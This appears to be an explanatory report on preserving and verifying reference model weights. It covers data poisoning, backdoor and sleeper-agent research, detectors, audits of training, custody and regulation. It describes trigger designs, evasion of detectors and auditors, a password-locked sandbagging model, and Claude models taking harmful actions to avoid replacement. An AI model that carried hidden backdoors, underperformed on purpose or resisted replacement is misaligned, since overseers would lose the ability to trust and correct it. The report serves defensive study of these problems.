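An α of 0 gives version 0, and an α of 1 gives version 144. If a weight has moved from 0.30 to 0.38, an α of 0.5 gives a blended weight of 0.34. For a model with an adapter, blending is the same as multiplying the adapter's correction by α.

A model's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to its weights. If it did, a half-and-half blend would bring refusals back up from 90% to 94% and lose half of what the model had learned since version 0. In practice, the blend may keep most of a new skill and recover most of the refusals, or it may do badly at both. The developer can make several blends, for instance with α at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and test each one.

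Interpolation works only if the two sets of weights correspond, which they normally do when one model is a moderately fine-tuned version of the other. Averaging two separately trained models usually produces nonsense. The interpolated model is a new model with its own hash, and the test results for the two original models don't apply to it.

Of the three corrections, distillation gives the developer the most control over what to restore. Interpolation gives the least control but takes the least compute to try. The developer should check that the improvement is real whichever correction it uses. Rao and colleagues found that models seemed to recover quickly from misalignment after a little corrective training, but most of this rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

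### Deciding which changes are faults

All these methods rely on a reference, which can show that a model has changed but not whether anyone wanted the change. A fall in refusals from 98% to 90% is a fault if the new answers explain how to make a nerve agent, but an improvement if version 0 had been refusing to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program. Pope and colleagues' method finds both intended and unintended changes. The developer still has to tell them apart, because correcting every difference would eventually turn version 144 back into version 0.

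The usual view is that written requirements must determine which differences from the reference need correcting. Before training, the developer states which behaviours must stay the same, which may vary and which the update should change. For example, the developer might require version 144 to refuse at least 98% of a fixed set of dangerous requests, keep its rate of code edits within five points of version 0's, and solve more programming problems. Answer length could vary. The developer can also use this list to decide where to apply a strong penalty and which prompts to use for distillation.

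This reply is right, but it understates the need for the reference. The developer can check the rule about dangerous requests on version 144 alone. It needs version 0 to check the rule about code edits and to find changes that nobody thought to write a rule about, such as the goblins in the metaphors of OpenAI's models.

A reference also helps when the rules are vague. A rule such as "does not flatter users" requires a judge, usually another language model, and Domingues and colleagues note that misalignment rates shift when a different judge scores the same answers. If a new judge gives version 144 a worse score, the developer can have it score version 0's answers too. A similar drop for both versions suggests that the new judge is stricter, while a drop for version 144 alone suggests that the model has changed. Comparing the versions still won't reveal a fault they share.

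The weak point is that the people who write the requirements can easily decide, after seeing an awkward result, that the change was intended, especially when the next release is due in five hours. The developer should therefore date each requirement and record who approved any exception. A small change that no requirement covers need not stop the next release, but the developer should decide whether it is acceptable before any version containing it becomes a new reference.

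## When the reference itself is flawed

Suppose version 0 has a backdoor that makes it write insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain company. If every later version has inherited the backdoor, comparing them with version 0 won't reveal it. If the developer restores version 0 after some unrelated failure, the restored file will pass its hash and signature checks but still contain the backdoor.

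A flawed reference can even lead a developer to undo a repair. If further training happened to weaken the backdoor, version 144 would differ from version 0 on prompts about that company. A developer who took this for drift might use distillation to restore the old behaviour.

An attacker can introduce a flaw into the reference model by poisoning its training data or interfering with training. Developers can also introduce one by mistake that their tests miss, as with the flattery in GPT-4o.

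### How little poisoned data it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens.

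With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

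The planted behaviour, producing gibberish, was very narrow and more a nuisance than a danger. The researchers chose it because they could measure it without fine-tuning. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern for AI agents with a backdoor that changes which tools they use but not the answer the user sees.

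These experiments leave two large gaps. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, though a backdoor that switched the model from English to German gradually weakened when they continued training on clean data. The model in the running example is also 77 times as large as the largest they trained from scratch, so backdooring it may take more or fewer than 250 documents.

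Attackers can reach training data without breaking into a company. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator who put malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then bypass its safeguards.

Filtering the data offers limited protection. Suppose the example model trained on 20 trillion tokens and a filter caught 99.9% of poisoned documents. An attacker would have to plant 250,000 documents for 250 to get through, but those 250,000 would total about 420 million tokens, or only 0.0021% of the data. If the filter also wrongly rejected 1% of the clean text, the developer would lose 200 billion useful tokens.

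Some poisoned data is hard to recognise. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In another attack, neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appeared in the training data, and the model learned both by generalising from other examples.

### What mathematicians have proved about hidden backdoors

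Inspecting the finished model may not help either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a bank that pays a dishonest outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company wants to sell customers a way to get any loan approved.

Their first result applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature, which a customer can encode in tiny changes to the application, such as the last digits of the loan amount. If the signature is valid, the model approves the loan. As long as nobody else can forge signatures, no efficient method can find an input on which the original and altered models differ just by querying them. However, the proof doesn't cover an inspector who can read the weights.

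The second result does cover such an inspector, even one who also has the training data, but only for two simple kinds of model, those that use random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. The company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data, but chooses starting numbers that look random and conceal a backdoor. To tell the resulting model from one without a backdoor, the inspector would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve.

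Large language models have many layers and are trained differently, so the second proof doesn't apply to version 0. It still rules out a general guarantee that careful enough inspection of the weights will find a backdoor. Both results assume a malicious trainer, so they matter more to an auditor who distrusts the developer than to a developer worried about poisoned web pages.

More encouragingly, Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that defenders can work out any rule planted through poisoned data by an attacker who can only label training examples. If the model learned to recognise the trigger from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can learn the rule by running the same training. Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with this.

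The defender first has to find those examples, and Kaneko's proof doesn't help with that. The proof is more useful after an attack, when the developer's logs may contain prompts that set off the backdoor. The developer could then learn the general rule and block new variations as well as the exact prompts in the logs.

### From Sleeper Agents to current detectors

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with backdoors to see whether ordinary safety training would remove them. One model behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gave 2024. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive fine-tuning, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, in which researchers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise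 its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer but still had the backdoor.

Later that year, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a simple probe could detect these models' bad behaviour. The probe, described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), measures how far a model's activations point in a particular direction. They found the direction without using examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts the probe's AUC above 99%. The probe detects that a model is about to misbehave on a particular prompt, so it can be used to monitor a running service, but it can't show that stored weights are safe unless someone happens to test them with the trigger.

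Microsoft's scanner, described in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), looks for the trigger itself. Models with backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so the scanner prompts the model to repeat parts of its training data. It then looks for phrases that have an unusual effect on the model's calculations and make its answers much less varied. It doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of the phrase often activates the backdoor too.

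According to the *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed malicious response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. The scanner did worse on backdoors that produce varied output, such as insecure code, and Microsoft tested it only on models with up to 14 billion weights.

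In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trained model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its response to a rare trigger. They then give both models thousands of other prompts and look for the ones where the activations differ most. This method does not rely on memorised examples.

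One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter didn't set off the backdoor, but they still produced differences about six standard deviations above normal. An investigator could therefore get close to the trigger without guessing it. The actual triggers also stood out in all eight models with backdoors. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to evade detection, its backdoor worked on only 13% to 48% of triggers.

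The test was somewhat favourable to the method, because the researchers included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. If the trigger is a random string of characters, no ordinary prompt is close to it, and the method may find nothing. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result doesn't prove a model is safe.

For the developer in the running example, the choice of clean model matters most. Using version 0 to check version 144 would probably miss any backdoor they share. A public model from another company is a better choice, though some differences will reflect the two companies' refusal policies. The developer could also run Microsoft's scanner, since the two methods detect different signs of a backdoor.

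### Why there is no expected hash during training

Detectors examine the finished model. The alternative is to check how the developer made it, but the methods that protect a stored file don't work for training. A server running version 144 should always hold the same weights, so any change is suspicious, whereas every training step is supposed to change them. Banerjee and Aarne point out that training has no stable reference hash to check against, because nobody knows the correct result of a step before performing it.

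An intruder who alters the training data between version 144 and version 145 therefore causes no mismatch, and the developer signs the resulting weights as it would for any other update.

One proposed answer is to record every step. Banerjee and Aarne suggest the record might contain the weights before and after the step, the data, the random seeds, the settings, the measured error, the gradients (the calculated directions of change) and the state of the optimizer, which turns gradients into new weights. They expect storage to become a major bottleneck.

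A common optimizer keeps two running averages for each weight. In the running example, these take up 8 TB at four bytes each. The weights and gradients add 2 TB each, for a total of 12 TB per step. If each release takes 100 steps, its records fill 1,200 TB, about a third of the space that a year of finished versions would need.

The developer can instead record a hash of every step and save the full state only occasionally. An auditor replays the steps between two saved states and checks that the results match. This works best if the replay gives exactly the same numbers, which ordinary training software doesn't guarantee because of rounding.

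### Training that others can repeat

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) presents a training system that removes these differences. It adds numbers in the same order on every type of hardware and calculates each random number from a seed and its position. It also keeps the training data in the same order however many machines the developer uses. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary GPU, a CPU or an Apple computer and get the same result, bit for bit.

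The Gensyn researchers used this system to train a model with 1.6 billion weights. They published the data, the code and a checkpoint from every 100 steps. Replaying the whole run on one machine would be infeasible, so they want many volunteers to check different steps. A commercial developer might not want to publish any of this, but it could give outside auditors private access. Its training would also be slower, because the fastest order of calculation differs between chips.

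### Checking a sample of steps

Earlier methods allowed for rounding differences. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that developers save checkpoints during training as evidence that they had done the work. A checker repeats some of the steps and accepts each result if it is close enough to the saved one. A developer can exploit that tolerance to cheat. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) presented ways to fake the records with a fraction of the computation that earlier attacks needed.

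*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that a fake record can also lead to the correct final weights through different training data. The same model could then have two acceptable histories, one that includes a certain document and one that doesn't. The method therefore can't reliably show that a developer left a poisoned document out.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) uses exact replay to check a company that fine-tunes a model for a customer. The company first seals its records with hashes so that it can't edit them later. The auditor chooses at random which steps to replay only after the records are sealed. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps exactly, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The saved state must include the optimizer, the random-number generator and the position in the data, because the visible weights alone aren't enough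 to continue the run.

Sampling is cheap but easily misses a brief attack. If k of N steps are false and the auditor picks s of them, the chance of picking at least one false step is

1 − [(N − k) choose s] ÷ [N choose s]

where "N choose s" is the number of ways to pick s steps from N. With 10 picks from 200 steps, the auditor has a 5% chance of hitting a single false step and a 41% chance if ten are false. For a 90% chance of hitting a single false step, the auditor would have to pick 180. The true chance of catching a fault can be somewhat higher, because replaying from a checkpoint also covers the steps before the chosen one.

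Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by picking more steps with unusual changes in the weights or the error. This put 9 of 15 steps with a false learning rate in the high-priority group, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. In tests on a smaller model, it cut the time needed for an equally effective audit by 49% or 67% for false learning rates, but increased it by 38% for skipped updates. Those figures depend on knowing the type of attack in advance, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

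### Cryptographic proofs of training

Zero-knowledge proofs can cover training steps as well as answers. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving each training step takes 16.8 seconds for a rank-8 adapter and 31.2 seconds for a rank-16 adapter. Proving 10,000 steps at rank 8 would take about 47 hours, though checking the combined proof takes only 0.13 seconds. Proving time grows roughly in proportion to the adapter's size, so proving the training of a 16 GB adapter would probably take far longer than the five hours between releases.

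Another kind of proof covers only the outcome of training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies how well a finished checkpoint does on a set of inputs, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on the number of training steps. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that the auditor can choose these inputs. This prevents the developer from lying about a score, but a model with a backdoor can still get the same score if none of the inputs contains the trigger.

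Even a complete proof of every training step shows only that the developer followed the declared method on the declared data. If that data contained 250 poisoned documents that nobody had noticed, the proof would be valid and the model would still have the backdoor. Xia and colleagues explicitly treat harmful data that the company has declared as out of scope. The second attack by Goldwasser and colleagues could also pass, because the trainer follows the method and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. They suggest that the checker supply those numbers, which takes almost no extra work and seems worth doing whenever an outsider will audit the training.

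For the running example, the most practical choice is probably to hash the data and settings for every release, save full training states occasionally, and replay a few random steps. The saved states take much less storage if the developer trains only an adapter. A 16 GB adapter and its optimizer state take up about 80 GB, compared with 10 TB for the full model.

### Why test results age

A test result describes what a particular method found on a particular date. Version 0's weights stay the same while test methods change. An evaluator who approved version 0 in 2025 could not have used the detectors that Microsoft and Haselhorst et al. published in 2026, and would not have known to look for poisoning techniques that researchers discovered later.

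Haselhorst and colleagues ran their new detection method on several models that others had published in 2024. They already knew what was wrong with most of these models, so the results don't show that the method finds unknown faults in old checkpoints. Keeping the weights is still valuable, because nobody can run a new detection method on a model if only its test report was kept.

The way the model is used can also change. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes a test in which the security company ProjectDiscovery put a backdoor in a small Qwen model. When the model ran inside a programming tool and the trigger appeared, it leaked the project's passwords and keys. Testing the model only through chat could easily miss this. If version 0 passed its evaluation as a chatbot and the developer later gives it access to tools, the old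 results cover only part of what it can now do.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. One suspect model in the study by Haselhorst and colleagues was a Gemma 2 model that other researchers had trained to hide its abilities. It answered multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contained a password. An evaluator without the password would greatly underestimate its abilities. The new method flagged multiple-choice questions as unusual without using any of the model's answers.

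Researchers trained this model to behave that way, so it isn't evidence that ordinary models do the same. But an attacker could use the same idea to hide a backdoor from evaluators. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that requires two triggers at once, one of which, such as a customer's name, would never appear in a developer's tests. A trigger based on the date could stay hidden if the evaluation happened before that date.

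### Several references, evaluators and developers

Keeping references from different stages helps when the fault entered between two of them. If someone poisoned the fine-tuning data, the pretrained base model is still clean, and the developer can fine-tune it again with better data. If the poison was in the pretraining data, the base model, version 0 and all 144 later versions may have the same backdoor. Checkpoints from early in pretraining might predate the poisoning, but starting again from one of them could cost almost as much as training a new one.

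Once investigators know the trigger, they can try it on each stored checkpoint to find when the backdoor appeared, then concentrate on the data from that period. Souly and colleagues found that backdoors started to work after a model had seen a certain number of poisoned examples, so the model may have seen the first poisoned document long before the first checkpoint that reacts to the trigger.

Independent evaluators are useful if they run different tests, because two teams that run the same public benchmarks are likely to miss the same faults. Evaluators also need enough access to the model. Banerjee and Aarne think evaluators are unlikely to find backdoors by querying a model from outside, and recommend examining its weights and training data as well.

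Banerjee and Aarne also suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work. A backdoor planted by an employee of one company would probably be absent from the other companies' models. This protection is weaker against poisoned web pages, because every developer that collects those pages may train on them. It is also weaker if one company trains its model on the answers of another company's model.

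The simplest remedy is to retest the stored copy. The developer in the running example could test version 0 every three months and whenever a promising new detector appears, using a copy outside the vault. Testing one model four times a year is much less work than testing 1,750 releases, so the developer can use slower and more thorough methods. Each result should record the date, the methods and the model's hash so that later evaluators can see what hasn't been tried.

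If version 0 fails a new test, its signature remains valid, so an engineer could still restore it in an emergency. The developer therefore has to mark it as unsafe in the signed list of versions that servers may load. The developer should also keep the file, which investigators need to study the fault, and test every descendant still in use.

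## Who controls the reference and what the law requires

A developer that discovers a backdoor in version 0 may be tempted to delete the version 0 file. Investigators need that file, but so does anyone who wants to sue the company. An outside organisation could hold a copy that the developer can't delete. The law also sometimes requires a developer to keep or destroy certain material.

### Developer, custodian or public authority

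No published standard seems to define who may do what with a reference copy. One sensible arrangement for each possible holder would be:

| Holder | Who may read the copy | Who may replace it | Who may delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The on-call engineer to restore it, two approvers to export it | Two approvers, by adding a new reference beside the old one | Two approvers, after checking for legal duties to keep it |
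| Independent custodian | Nobody without the developer's key | Nobody, though the developer may deposit new references | The custodian, after giving the developer and the evaluators notice |
| Public authority | Inspectors, for purposes that a law defines | Nobody, though the developer may deposit new references | The authority, under fixed rules on how long to keep it |

Keeping the copy in-house is the cheapest and fastest option. No outsider sees the weights, and an engineer can restore version 0 without asking another organisation. A published hash stops the company from passing off another file as version 0, but an auditor still has to trust the company not to destroy the original.

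An independent custodian, such as an escrow company or a university, makes deletion harder, but it also adds another place from which the weights could be stolen. A custodian that serves ten developers could have all their models stolen in one break-in, so it needs security at least as good as its most careful client's. Storing 2 TB costs little, but guards, specialist staff and audits are expensive. If the developer pays for this, the custodian has a reason to keep the developer happy.

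A public authority doesn't depend on the developer's money and can make deposits compulsory. But its collection of weights would attract the most capable foreign intelligence agencies, the attackers that RAND's highest security level is designed to defend against. Developers may also fear that the government will use the weights for its own purposes, especially if they are based in another country.

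In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) address a related question, who should enforce security rules, by studying seven US compliance regimes in industries such as nuclear, chemicals and health care. They expect government-enforced standards to achieve the most security, at the greatest cost to companies. Industry-run certification would burden companies less but would probably be weaker, because they could choose not to join. An authority can inspect and fine a developer without possessing its weights, which would provide much of the benefit of public custody without creating another target for attackers.

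### Sharing control of one copy

The three parties can also divide control. The developer keeps its own copy for emergencies and gives the custodian an encrypted one. It then splits the decryption key into three shares, one each for the developer, the custodian and the authority. Any two shares can rebuild the key.

A thief who steals from the custodian gets an unreadable file and one share, which is useless on its own. The developer and the custodian can open the copy together for a new test. If the developer refuses to cooperate or goes bankrupt, the custodian and the authority can open it without the developer. Those two could also open it improperly, so the contract needs to specify when they are allowed to.

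The custodian has to be sure it received the right file. The hash of an encrypted file doesn't match the hash in the evaluation report, so the custodian's staff should watch the developer hash the weights and then encrypt them.

Most developers probably don't need an encrypted outside copy. It is simpler for them to keep the weights and give outsiders only the hash, which a thief couldn't use to recover the weights. An outside copy is worth the extra trouble when people might later need to investigate a model that its developer would rather not revisit.

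### EU rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest technical requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include recruitment tools, credit-scoring tools and some medical devices. A general-purpose assistant like the one in the running example isn't automatically high-risk. But a company that licenses such an assistant and turns it into a recruitment tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from a Brussels research centre. The company must then carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements.

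Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their life and to resist attempts to alter them. Systems that keep learning must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose the recruiting tool favours graduates of one university, the company hires them, and the tool then learns from those hires what a good candidate looks like. Comparing the updated tool with version 0 could show that this preference was growing.

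The article suggests backups but does not require them. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", which may include backup plans. A provider could therefore comply in some other way and keep no old weights. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies several shortcomings in these provisions but concludes that they do require resilience against disruptions to performance.

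### Changes planned in advance

Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The change need not involve the weights. Recital 128, an explanatory passage in the Act, gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

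Under an exception for systems that keep learning, changes don't count as substantial if the provider described them in the first assessment and in its technical documentation. In the running example, the provider would need 1,750 new assessments a year in the worst case, but none if every release made only the changes it had described.

The line between a routine update and a substantial one is still unclear. CERRE imagines a retailer that regularly retrains its recruiting tool on the last twelve months of applications, which could slightly shift how well the tool works for different groups. In another version, the supplier replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. Whether either change is substantial depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated, so providers have a reason to define the planned changes broadly. A plan that allowed "any retraining" would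 restrict almost nothing, so a useful plan would need measurable limits, such as a maximum difference in accuracy between groups.

The first assessment also serves as a fixed baseline, so a provider has to compare version 144 with the assessed version, not with version 143. Keeping the assessed weights would let the provider run a disputed test on both versions. It could also save work, because EU product guidance doesn't require a company to repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification didn't affect. When an update may alter any weight, comparing the two versions directly is a good way to find out which aspects it didn't affect.

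A reference for one system may not be enough if several systems work together. CERRE describes a hospital where one model estimates the risk of surgery and passes its score to two others, which advise on anaesthetics and monitor for complications. A planned update makes the first model more accurate for elderly patients. The other two may then get worse, even though nobody has changed them, because their developers tested them with the old scores. To reproduce such a fault, investigators would need the version of every model in the chain.

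The Act may also apply to limited releases. It exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Sending 1% of users' requests to version 145 could therefore make the test subject to the Act. CERRE wants regulators to clarify this because a strict reading would burden every company that tests new models on users, and a loose one would let companies avoid the Act by calling a release a test.

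### The amended dates and the ten-year record

The requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, postponed them from August 2026. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The amendment did not postpone Article 43, but it did postpone the provider's duty to carry out an assessment and the requirements the assessment tests, so in practice assessments will follow the same dates.

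Providers will have to keep technical documentation, records of the quality system and records of certain approved changes for ten years after they put a system on the market. They will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months. The ten-year requirement does not cover weights, so an authority investigating version 0 in 2035 could have a detailed description of a model that nobody can run any more.

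### General-purpose models and the EU code of practice

Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. These models don't go through a conformity assessment, so there is no assessed baseline to compare later versions against. Providers of the most capable models must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the buildings and machines that hold it.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should keep a register of every device and location where unreleased weights are stored, encrypt those weights, and restrict access to them. They should also update their report on a model's risks if something materially undermines the reasons for calling those risks acceptable. The register would help a developer who keeps reference weights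 in a vault, but the code doesn't require a vault or a fixed reference.

### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for planned changes. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell a device that uses AI. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025, recommends that the plan contain:

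- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their likely effects.

If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time. For example, a plan for software that finds tumours in scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the new version misses no more tumours than the authorized version on a fixed set of test images.

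Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff capture ultrasound images of the heart, is an early example of an authorized device. The FDA authorized it in February 2020 and later drew attention to the manufacturer's use of such a plan for future modifications. The FDA did not issue draft guidance on these plans until April 2023, and it finalized the guidance in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024).

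Under US device law, some manufacturers get clearance by showing that their device is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, they must compare theirs with the version the FDA originally authorized, not with one changed under the plan. This prevents a series of small changes from moving the standard, though the rule does not cover storing the original weights.

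The FDA's system would suit a model that changes a few times a year in predictable ways. A manufacturer would probably struggle to describe in advance what 1,750 updates trained on users' reactions will do, but it could at least commit to tests that every update must pass and to a comparison with the authorized version.

### State laws in the US

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is the main state law on this subject. It requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer. They must also publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law doesn't define that phrase, so a developer making small updates every five hours has to decide when they add up to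 a substantial change. A fixed reference would let the developer measure how much the model has changed in total.

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and gives developers 72 hours to report serious incidents.

The AI Act, the EU code, the FDA's guidance on change plans and both state laws regulate security, documents and reports. None of them requires a developer to keep a verified reference copy of its weights apart from the deployed model, although having one makes it easier to comply.

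### When a developer has to destroy weights

Other rules can require deletion. The AI Act leaves EU privacy law in force, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. Deleting someone's messages from a training set doesn't remove what the model has already learned from them. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous. If a developer used the data unlawfully, regulators can in some cases order it to erase the model itself.

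The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to destroy models. One of them was Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about its use of face recognition and had broken a promise to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those people's photos and videos, the face data of users who hadn't given express consent, and any face-recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos.

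To comply with an order like this, a developer with a vault has to find and delete every copy, including those on offline drives and those held by the custodian, but write-once storage is designed to prevent deletion. If the copies are encrypted, the developer can instead destroy the key, or three of the five shares if it has split the key. The regulator would still have to accept this as deletion, and a contract with the custodian should cover it in advance.

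Old references can also reduce how much training has to be redone. Suppose the unlawful data was first used to train version 60 in the running example. All 85 versions from 60 to 144 may have learned from it. If the developer has kept version 59 and can show which data went into it, the developer can resume training from there. A developer that kept only recent versions might have to go back to the base model.

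### When a court requires the developer to keep them

A lawsuit can prevent deletion. US companies generally have to preserve evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and courts can order them to keep more. In May 2025, a court hearing copyright claims by the New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had chosen to delete. The order did not cover weights, and the continuing duty to preserve conversations ended that September.

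The same principle could apply to a checkpoint. If someone claims that version 60 gave them dangerous advice, its weights may be the best evidence, since an expert could ask the model the same question again. The developer would then have to suspend its deletion schedule for that version. But a privacy regulator might want the version erased.

EU privacy law makes an exception for data needed for legal claims, but only as far as the claim requires. A reasonable compromise would be to take version 60 off every server, keep one encrypted copy, and let the court decide who may use the key. When the case ends, the developer can destroy it. The write-once period should be short and renewable so that the lock doesn't far outlast the case, since a developer can extend a lock but can't shorten it.

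### Anthropic's promise to preserve its models

Some developers choose to keep old weights for reasons of their own. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. From November 2025, the promise also covers new models with significant internal use. Anthropic gives four reasons:

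- In safety tests, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other way to object. Keeping the weights makes retirement reversible, which Anthropic hopes will make models less likely to behave this way.
- Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable.
- Researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
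- Models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences, which Anthropic considers the most speculative reason.

The company also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to keep the transcript with the weights, though it did not commit to acting on the model's preferences.

Storing a model is much cheaper than running it. Anthropic calls preservation a small, low-cost step, but says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. After retiring Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, it still kept the model available to paying users of its website and, on request, to programmers. Anthropic does not promise to do the same for other models in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

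The commitment doesn't fully provide for a reference copy. Anthropic doesn't mention publishing hashes or letting an outsider hold or check the files. It also doesn't specify whether every update counts as a released model, which would matter a lot for a model updated every five hours. And a promise to keep weights indefinitely can't override an order to destroy them.

The blogger Zvi (2025), in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights as going beyond anything he had seen elsewhere. But he pointed out that the promise ends if the company does, and suggested arranging for others to take over the weights. An independent custodian with an encrypted copy could do this. The closest parallel at OpenAI is an informal remark about one model, rather than a general policy. When ChatGPT dropped GPT-4 in April 2025, Sam Altman wrote that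 the company would keep the model's weights on a special hard drive for future historians.

### Publishing the weights

A developer could solve the custody problem by publishing version 0. With thousands of copies around the world, nobody could quietly delete or replace it. Outside researchers could test it with new methods, and users could compare it with the deployed model without asking permission.

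The developer would also lose control over who uses it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of how governments and companies handle published weights, stresses that a developer cannot recall them and that users can remove their safeguards with further training. If a regulator later ordered version 0 destroyed, the developer could delete only its own copies. The study found no common standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model, and proposes basing the degree of openness on a careful assessment of the risks.

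According to Help Net Security's report on guidance that Microsoft and NVIDIA published in October 2026, anyone who has a model's weights can change or remove its safety behaviour, so the original developer can no longer enforce its safeguards everywhere. Companies that run such models may need to supply their own filters, access limits and monitoring. They may also receive a copy that someone else has modified and repackaged. Merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections while it still does its tasks well.

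Users can still check whether they have the original by using a cryptographic signature to confirm that their file matches the published one. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend doing this before testing how a model behaves. They explain, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." If a model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an unresolved risk.

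In an attack called BadEngram, researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights, in a part that some newer models use to recall facts. In a trillion-weight model, that would be about 200 million weights. Ordinary tests could easily miss the backdoor, but the changed weights would no longer match the original hash.

Publishing the weights is therefore reasonable for a model that would do little harm if misused. For a more dangerous model, publishing only the signed hash is safer, but outsiders then can't test the model.
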